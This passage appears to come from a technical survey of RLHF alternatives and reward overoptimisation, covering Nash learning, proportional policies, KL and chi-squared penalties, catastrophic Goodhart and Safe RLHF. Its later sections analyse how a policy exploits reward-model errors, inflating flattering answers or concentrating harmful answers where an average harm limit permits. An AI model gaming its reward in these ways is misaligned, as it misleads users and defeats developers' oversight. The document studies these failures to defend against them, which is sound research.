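The colour example converges faster than these worst-case numbers. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, the first step produces the IPO policy, which favours red. After the second step, red has 51 per cent and blue has 47. After the third, blue leads by 55 to 43, and its share then rises towards 64 per cent.

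The theorem assumes that developers can list every response and calculate its exact win rate. Munos and colleagues approximate the procedure for language models. The current model writes one answer, a blend of the current and starting models writes another, and the preference model's comparison of the two answers serves as the reward.

### Why a 40 per cent minority gets nothing

Ana and Bob make up 40 per cent of the group, and Nash learning without a penalty never gives them their favourite answer, red. The more often a policy answers red, the less often it is preferred to a policy that always answers blue. The same would be true if Ana and Bob made up 49 per cent.

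Kim and colleagues object that this also makes the outcome unstable. If support for two responses shifts from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, the policy switches from always giving one to always giving the other. But Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of Nash learning. In their example, three types of people form a cycle, and a small change in the size of the groups changes the equilibrium probabilities only slightly, whereas RLHF jumps from one response to another. Both descriptions are correct, because the equilibrium moves smoothly while a cycle persists and jumps when one response replaces another as the Condorcet winner.

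Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about minorities. Under their model of random rankings, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows, so the equilibrium almost always mixes several responses. They also prove that, without ties, these responses all come from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Some members of that set may still get no probability. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle but the equilibrium uses only three.

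A mixture of different responses can still express only one opinion. Suppose the options are red and a hundred shades of blue. The five people's votes may form cycles among the shades, even though each shade beats red by three votes to two. The equilibrium would then include many shades of blue but never red. Language models can phrase one opinion in countless ways, so the number of different answers is weak evidence of whether minority opinions are represented.

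### Agreement with RLHF when one reward fits everyone

If a single Bradley-Terry reward matches every win rate, the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues confirm that RLHF and Nash learning both converge to this response as the penalty goes to zero.

Nash learning and RLHF can still differ when the penalty is positive. With only two answers, Nash learning gives the same policy as IPO. That policy is less extreme than RLHF's at the same τ because win rates stay between 0 and 1, while rewards can be any size.

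Munos and colleagues show that this is more than a matter of scale, because the policy with the highest average reward can lose most comparisons with another policy. They take three responses with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. The highest average reward is about 0.73, from a policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Always giving the third response averages 0.69, but it beats the other policy in 50.5 per cent of comparisons. The second response's large reward raises the other policy's average, but in a comparison a win counts once, however large the margin.

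### The guarantee on average utility

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion, its worst-case loss of average utility, matches the lower bound D = S/s for any sampling distribution and any KL limit. The proof needs only the straight-line bounds used for RLHF, with S = β/4 and s = σ(β) − 1/2.

Let the KL limit define the set of policies that developers allow. A mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, so the minimax argument still works, and some allowed policy π* wins at least half of its comparisons with every other allowed policy. Let π° be the allowed policy with the highest average utility, and write U(π) for the average utility of a policy. Averaging the upper bound over the answers of both policies gives

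0 ≤ P(π* ≻ π°) − 1/2 ≤ S U(π*) − s U(π°).

Rearranging, U(π°) ≤ (S/s) U(π*) = D U(π*). The sampling distribution never enters, because the game uses the win rates themselves.

Nash learning's advantage over RLHF matters most under a KL limit. In the earlier example, such a limit ruled out Ideal, and RLHF chose Niche. Nash learning instead chooses Plain, which most people prefer to Niche, and this raises average utility from about 0.03 to 0.194.

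The proof assumes that the preference model is exact. In that example, comparisons of Plain with Niche were extremely rare, so if a preference model were trained on limited data, its prediction for that pair would be a guess. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling distribution still matters in this way.

Nash learning is also not always better, despite its good worst case. When the five people choose without noise and the trio only slightly prefers blue, Nash learning still picks blue, even though red has the higher average utility.

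### Errors in the preference model

A neural network will not estimate every win rate correctly. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, analyse how much this matters by replacing each win rate P_ij in the game with Ψ(P_ij), where Ψ can be almost any function. They find that the game always selects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if

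Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

So a preference model can be badly wrong about the size of a majority as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers and gives a score of one half when it compares a response with itself.

Keeping the policy inside the Smith set is more demanding. For functions that are continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that it also requires

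Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

For a preference model, this means that the estimates for i over j and for j over i must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

A violation can make the game select a response that loses to every alternative. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, and a fourth loses to each of them by 47 to 53. The preference model estimates the fourth response's win rates correctly, but for each pair within the cycle it gives the winner 0.55 and the loser 0.33, which do not sum to one. Against an even mixture of the first three, each of those responses then appears to win (0.5 + 0.55 + 0.33)/3 = 46 per cent of the time, and the fourth 47 per cent, so the game selects the fourth with certainty. Developers can prevent this by querying the model on each pair in both orders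 and averaging the first estimate with one minus the second.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth function of the win rates can serve as a payoff that makes the equilibrium match people's preferences for every population, even when everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. Matching here means giving each response a probability proportional to exp(r_i). Better estimates cannot remove this limit. One payoff does work, but computing it requires the total number of possible responses, which for a language model is enormous and unknown. The theorem covers only the payoff, so developers could still add an entropy term, as Xiao and colleagues did for RLHF.

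### The record in experiments

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising Reddit posts, using PaLM 2, a large Google model, to judge the summaries. Every trained model beat the starting model in at least 94 per cent of comparisons. The table shows how they did against an RLHF model.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| Blend with a small weight (0.125) on the starting model | 59.8% |
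| The current model itself | 48.9% |
| The starting model only | 14.8% |

The last row shows why the choice of opponent matters. A model trained only to beat a weak, fixed opponent can do so 94 per cent of the time and still lose badly to a better one. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because they used different learned models for the two methods and did not tune the settings carefully.

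The Gemma 2 experiment is cleaner but much narrower, since it used a small model and one-word answers. Together, the two experiments show that the method can be run on language models and finds the predicted equilibrium in simple cases. Neither used a current frontier model or measured whether real minorities fared better.

### Policies in proportion to the population

Some methods for serving minorities, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, usually need labels for who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues use only anonymous comparisons and aim for a policy that gives each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first.

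The comparisons do not reveal that share, but they limit it. People who rank response i first will pick it against anything, so their share cannot exceed any of i's win rates. The tightest limit is

u_i = the lowest win rate of i against any other response.

The method then sets

π_i = u_i / Σ_j u_j.

For the five people, blue's lowest win rate is 0.6, red's is 0.4 and green's is 0. The policy names blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, the same proportions as the people's first choices.

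Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. It is monotonic, so moving a response up never lowers its probability. It respects unanimous preferences. It gives each response at least a fraction 1/Σ_j u_j of its supporters' share. Finally, it limits manipulation, so a group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. In the colour example, a tighter version of this bound shows that neither group can gain by misreporting, whereas under RLHF even Carla alone can.

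The guarantee on shares weakens as the number of responses grows. Suppose half of people rank red over green over blue and the other half rank them in reverse, so every win rate is 50 per cent. The win rates would be the same if the two favourites were any other pair of colours, with the third always in the middle. Any policy must give some colour a probability of at most a third, and in two of these three populations half of people rank that colour first. A method that uses only win rates therefore cannot guarantee every colour more than two-thirds of its share. Kim and colleagues show that with M responses the limit is 2/M, or 2 per cent for 100 responses.

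Near-copies are a more practical problem. If the options include nine shades of blue and people are evenly split between any two of them, each shade's lowest win rate is 0.5. Red's probability then falls from 40 to 8 per cent, although it has as many supporters as before. Developers would need to group answers by meaning before applying the rule.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, since no policy can always choose blue and also sometimes choose red. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying u_i by exp(κu_i) before normalising. At κ = 0 the result is proportional, and as κ grows the policy concentrates on the response with the best worst-case win rate. With κ = 10, the policy would choose blue for the five people 92 per cent of the time.

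They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In the table, the win rate is against a film chosen at random. The share is the lowest value, across all films, of what a film received divided by its supporters' share.

| Method | Win rate | Smallest fraction of share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional (κ = 0) | 59.9% | 49% |

The average u_i of 0.189 guarantees only 26 per cent, so the method did much better than its worst case. In exchange, it lost most of its advantage over a random choice.

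The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on questions about ten colours, with 1,000 simulated people. The smallest fraction rose from zero under DPO to 9 per cent, but the win rate against the starting model fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On more realistic prompts, the fraction rose from 13 per cent under DPO to 14 per cent when simulated groups preferred different levels of expertise, and from 38 to 50 per cent when they preferred different styles. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into groups in both of these tests, and the researchers acknowledge that its mistakes add noise.

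### A set of rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) fits several reward functions instead of one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. A separate policy can then be trained on each reward function.

In the colour example, all five people prefer red to green, so every reward in the set must rank red above green, which leaves three possible rankings. Blue beats red 60 per cent of the time and beats green equally often, so 60 per cent of the rewards must rank blue over red over green, and 40 per cent red over green over blue. The set reproduces the two groups without any information about who belongs to them. A system that picked one of these rewards at random for each user would name blue 60 per cent of the time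 and red 40 per cent.

Calibration does not always identify the groups. In the population where every win rate is 50 per cent, one calibrated set has red and blue as its favourites and another has green and blue, and the comparisons cannot be used to tell them apart.

The set can be small. If developers could draw k people at random and give each a reward that matched their ranking, the estimated share of people who prefer one option to another would have a standard error of at most 1/(2√k), which is 10 percentage points for 25 rewards. Deciding which reward to use for each user is harder. Picking at random gives two in five people their favourite colour only by luck, and letting users choose requires them to know which preferences each policy reflects.

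### Several answers to choose from

A system can avoid some of this difficulty by offering several answers and letting the user pick one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies models that do this with k answers. The aim is for the user to prefer one of these k answers to any single rival answer as often as possible.

The solution extends the Nash game to k + 1 players. Each submits one answer and the user picks a favourite, with ties broken at random. In a symmetric equilibrium, every player uses the same policy and wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can win more often by switching. So if a model draws k answers independently from this policy, a rival's answer beats them all at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and the model wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This guarantee is one half for a single answer, as in ordinary Nash learning, two-thirds for two answers and 90 per cent for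 nine. A rival can always copy the model's policy and win 1/(k + 1) of the time, so independent draws cannot guarantee more.

For the five people, the equilibrium with two answers is blue 80 per cent of the time and red 20 per cent. With four answers the split is 64 to 36, and it approaches 60 to 40 as the number of answers grows. A policy from ordinary Nash learning gains little from a second answer, because both answers would be blue. It would still lose to red 40 per cent of the time, or 49 per cent if 49 per cent of people preferred red.

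Offering one red and one blue answer would please all five people, whereas independent draws might all be the same color. But the user has to read the extra answers, and an agent that must take a single action cannot offer a choice. Offering a choice also does not protect other people if the user picks something harmful.

### The five people under each method

The table gives the distribution each method approaches with unlimited data from the five people, assuming equal sampling, a uniform reference model, and a penalty weight that goes to zero unless the row specifies one.

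| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, DPO or IPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference matching (entropy weight 1) | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Copeland RLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| Proportional policy | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Calibrated rewards, one picked at random | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Two answers to choose from (each answer) | 20% | 80% | 0% |

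## Does staying close to the starting model protect against a wrong reward?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model protects well against some errors in the reward but hardly at all against others. The colour example has a mild error, because the fitted reward ranks red first even when Carla, Dario and Eve strongly prefer blue and average utility is 0.60 for blue, 0.46 for red and 0.20 for green. The table shows what the best policy achieves as the penalty weakens, when the reference model names each colour a third of the time.

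| Penalty weight τ | Average learned reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.31 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.484 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.466 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.305 | 0.460 |

Utility rises at first because the policy drops green, which the reward correctly ranks last. Once τ falls below about 0.45, utility declines because the policy shifts from blue to red. This is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The harm is small here because all three colours appear many times in the reward model's training data. A language model can write answers unlike anything people have compared, and the reward model's errors on those could be much larger.

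### How much reward a small divergence can buy

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as true utility plus an error:

r_i = u_i + e_i.

When a policy maximises the reward r under a KL penalty, the effect on utility depends on how often the reference model produces answers with very large errors.

The formula for the best policy gives a useful limit. Its penalised score is τ log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) under the reference model. No policy can do better, so a policy with KL divergence K must satisfy

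average reward ≤ τK + τ log Z.

This is true for every positive τ, so the tightest limit comes from the τ that makes the right-hand side smallest. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then log Z = s²/(2τ²), the best choice is τ = s/√(2K), and

average reward ≤ s√(2K).

A divergence of 2 can therefore raise the average by at most two standard deviations, and a divergence of 0.02 by at most 0.2. The same limit applies to utility on its own.

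The argument fails for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. For these rewards, Z is infinite for every τ, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

Suppose the reference model gives a mediocre answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000. A policy that gives it 1 per cent of the time has a divergence of

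0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082.

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. The mistaken reward adds 10 to the policy's average reward, and with τ = 1 the penalty subtracts only 0.08.

A policy can exploit larger errors while staying even closer to the starting model. Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer with an error above t is 1/t², which is one in a million at t = 1,000, and the policy gives such answers with probability 10/t. The policy's average error is then at least 10 for every t. The last column assumes that utility follows a normal distribution.

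| Size of the errors | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | KL divergence | Most that average utility can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.082 | 0.41 standard deviations |
| Above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the move in the first row would require 9.9 nats. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would require about 5,000 nats.

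Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference model. If utility is light-tailed, these policies end up with no more utility than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

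The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may find others. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which could allow utility to rise. They worry more about developers holding the divergence fixed, because a policy that already earns a huge reward from errors loses little if quality falls. Capping the reward rules out unlimited gains, but a cap can itself be a mistake. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

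### When the error does less harm

The companion theorem shows that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's average utility grows without limit as τ goes to zero.

Suppose the reward r is the sum of utility u and an error e. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/τ), which equals exp(u/τ) × exp(e/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for diverging from that model. If the error is independent of utility, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels. For a given τ, the policy's utility then has the same distribution as if developers had trained on utility itself. But some of the divergence comes from favoring answers with high error. If utility and error are both normal with the same variance, half of any gain in reward is a gain in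 utility, and a divergence of 10 nats raises average utility by 3.2 standard deviations instead of 4.5.

(The theorem also needs a best policy to exist at every τ. Normal tails guarantee this, but if the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), Z becomes infinite once τ reaches 1.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate it. They give an example in which utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, while middling answers get a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and unbiased. But a middling answer can reach a reward of 10 with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, whereas any other answer needs a utility 10 standard deviations above average. Nearly all the answers with very high rewards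 are therefore middling. However high the cut-off, their average utility never gets past about 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors, so the limit is 1.)

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores on the random strings was ambiguous.

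Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest score was 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing that sequence was about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is far less reward per nat than the one-in-a-million answer above gives.

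This is reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also don't show that errors are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

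### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the GPT-3 models' answers.

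They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. It also has a built-in safeguard, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. With n = 1,000, the one-in-a-million answer reaches at most 0.1 per cent.

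Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constant a measures the early gain, and b measures how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Halving b with a unchanged would double the peak gain and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

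Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was almost the same for every reward model size and only b changed, so a larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller policies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

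In this experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so Gao and colleagues liken it to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

If the errors had been independent normal noise, gold scores would have risen throughout, so the decline also rules that out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors tended to have low utility, though they can't rule out that these reward models had heavy tails.

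Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that average utility can rise by no more than

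s √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ),

where s is the standard deviation of utility and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with K is the limit derived above. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average.

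Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data support a divergence of 5.3 nats and a gain of 3.3 standard deviations. With a million, they support 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations. Collecting a hundred times as much data raises the maximum supported gain by only 37 per cent. Divergence beyond the supported amount brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies trained from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data covered 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold scores for both best-of-n and policies of the exponential form, with or without noise in the labels.

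The fit is very good, but the theory is simpler than real training. It treats each answer's utility as an independent draw, so comparing some answers gives no information about any others, whereas real reward models generalise across answers. The "truth" was again another model's score, which may share errors with the proxies.

### A stricter penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose adding one based on the chi-squared divergence,

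χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_i π_i² / π_ref,i − 1.

The chi-squared divergence heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 (0.01²/0.000001), compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. In the table of ever larger errors, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in every row.

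Limiting a policy's chi-squared divergence (χ²) from the reference model limits how much average reward can rise, because the increase is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. This bound applies to many heavy-tailed rewards, but only if the standard deviation is finite. If the chance of an error above t fell as 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite, and a policy could exploit the errors even with almost no chi-squared divergence.

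Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This is equivalent to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. If the rewards span a range R, no answer can become more than 1 + R/τ times as likely as under the starting model. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/τ). For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 11 with χPO and about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone.

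An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows the benefit of staying close. A reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each 0.5 per cent of the time. Everything else it writes is worth 0. In 100 comparisons of its answers, there is a 13 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case the reward model may mix up their scores.

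| Policy | Decent answer | Overrated rare answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO, τ = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With the most favourable τ for each, the KL penalty delivers 0.42 and χPO 0.48.

The formal guarantee bounds how far χPO's policy can fall short of any other policy π° in utility. With n comparisons, the bound is proportional to √(C/n), where C = Σ_i π°_i²/π_ref,i measures how poorly the reference model covers π°. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. Even χPO's guarantee is weak when the best policy relies on answers the reference model hardly ever gives. The best τ also depends on quantities that developers don't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee when preferences do not follow a reward, as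 in Nash learning.

### Cautious scores from several reward models

Another approach leaves the penalty unchanged and makes the reward more conservative. Developers train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest of their scores, or by the average minus an amount that increases with their disagreement. This lowers the scores of answers on which the models disagree, however close the policy is to its starting model. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such ensembles can reduce overoptimisation.

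Taking the lowest score from several reward models prevents an answer from being overrated only if at least one model does not overrate it, so the protection depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If five models each independently overrated a random one in a million answers, all five would overrate only one in 10³⁰. But models trained on the same comparisons will often share mistakes.

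Using the lowest score from several reward models takes extra computation and creates a bias against unfamiliar answers. The lowest of five independent normal estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar answers and 1 on unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar answer has to be about 1.05 better to get the same score on average.

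### Methods that adapt to the tail

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of penalties called Rényi divergences:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log( Σ_i π_i^α π_ref,i^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

The order α sets how heavily the penalty weighs large increases in an answer's probability. As α approaches 1, the penalty becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), which is 4.6 for the one-in-a-million answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the average reward when the chance of a reward above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), even for heavy tails with θ below 1. But the theorem limits only the learned reward, so it doesn't ensure that utility improves.

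In their experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to a power, because ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed. With a power of 8, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. Under the KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty with α from 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a policy learned to write nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrated. Part of the difference may reflect a stricter penalty, since the penalty's weight was the same throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

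*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts to each prompt without training. The model generates many answers, and the method picks one at random with weights that depend on the reward. The weights range from exponential, as under a KL penalty, to linear, as under a chi-squared penalty. With exponential weights and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as an equally common one with a reward of 0.5. With linear weights and the same coefficient, it is only 1.8 times as likely.

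Rewards here have a fixed maximum, so "heavy tail" instead means that many answers score close to that maximum. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then gains little and mostly selects for error, so the method moves towards linear weights. When high scores are rare, it moves towards exponential weights.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. As the number of answers grew to 1,024, best-of-n often became less accurate, and linear weights stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher peak than linear weights and did not decline as best-of-n did. Its theory supports the direction of the adjustment but not the exact formula. Estimating the tail is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, so every response requires a lot of computation.

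### The faults of the starting model

A tight penalty also preserves the reference model's flaws. In the earlier example, where the reference model names green 98 per cent of the time, a policy trained with a KL penalty at τ = 0.1 almost stops naming green. A policy trained with χPO at the same weight still names it 76 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues reply that a stricter form of penalty needs less weight. At a weight of τ = 0.01, χPO also drops green, and it names red 65 per cent of the time and blue 35 per cent. With the KL penalty at the same weight, the policy names red every time, so if the reward model ranks red and blue wrongly, the policy always gives the worse of the two answers. But developers must find the right τ without knowing the true utilities. If τ is too large, the policy keeps the starting model's faults, and if it is too small, the policy exploits the reward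 model's errors. Developers can also collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model, which changes the problem because the reward is no longer fixed.

Staying close to the reference model, however closeness is measured, doesn't help much when the reward is wrong about common answers. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 30 per cent of its answers, and the reward model overrates flattering answers by 1. Raising their share to 90 per cent adds 0.6 to the average reward. At τ = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.08 with KL and 0.17 with χPO, both too small to prevent it. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also block most useful changes of the same size.

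## What changes when limits on harm, length or group welfare are added?

If developers can measure a particular harm, they can limit that harm directly and leave the model free to change in other ways.

### The price of a limit

Let c_i be the cost of response i, such as how harmful it is, and let b be the budget, the highest average cost that developers accept. The problem is then to

maximise Σ_i π_i r_i − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to Σ_i π_i c_i ≤ b.

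The standard approach replaces the limit with a price λ, which is at least zero, for each unit of cost:

Σ_i π_i (r_i − λc_i) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λb.

For a fixed λ, the last term is a constant, and the rest is the ordinary RLHF objective with r_i − λc_i as the reward. The best policy therefore has the familiar form:

π_i ∝ π_ref,i exp( (r_i − λc_i)/τ ).

Raising the penalty weight λ never increases the average of the penalized quantity. The right λ is the smallest one that brings the policy within the limit, which is zero if the policy already meets the limit without a penalty. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses the same argument, which requires that some policy can stay strictly within the limit.

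In the colour example, suppose red has a cost of 1 and the other colours have a cost of 0. The table uses τ = 1 and a uniform reference model.

| Budget | Price λ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.65 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| 0 | Infinite | 0% | 78% | 22% |

At a budget of 0.25, λ = 1.15 means a slightly larger budget would raise the best score by about 1.15 per unit of added budget. Raising the budget to 0.26, for example, adds 0.011 to the score. Blue and green use the same amount of the budget, so the odds between them stay at about 3.5 to 1 in every row. The limit on red therefore makes both blue and green more common, although all five people prefer red to green.

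The limit changes the policy's answers even as the KL penalty weight τ goes to zero. Without the limit, the policy always answers red, but with a budget of 0.25 it approaches 25 per cent red and 75 per cent blue.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on average harm is much weaker than a limit on each response. With an average limit of 0.25, a model can give a harmful answer to every prompt of one type, as long as that type makes up no more than a quarter of all prompts. It will tend to do so where harm earns the most reward. Suppose a harmful answer adds 5 to the reward on a quarter of prompts and 0.5 on the rest. With a very small τ, the best policy gives harmful answers to all of that quarter and to no other prompts.

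If harm scores can be negative, very safe answers can also offset dangerous ones in the average. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores 9 have an average of zero.

A limit on each response would rule all this out. In the colour example, if every answer must have a cost of at most 0.25, the model can never answer red (last row of the table).

Both limits apply to the finished policy. Developers who also want to avoid harm during training must keep every policy they try within the limit. In the colour example, they could not start from the reference model, because it names red a third of the time, which exceeds the limit of 0.25.

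### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. For example, of two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer, one might win on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model.

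Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, because comparisons alone cannot locate it. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on that boundary, whose cost is zero. A response with cost C adds −log σ(C) to the loss if people label it unsafe and −log σ(−C) if they label it safe.

The goal was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the method limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Training alternated between updating the language model and updating λ, which rose when the average cost exceeded the limit and fell otherwise.

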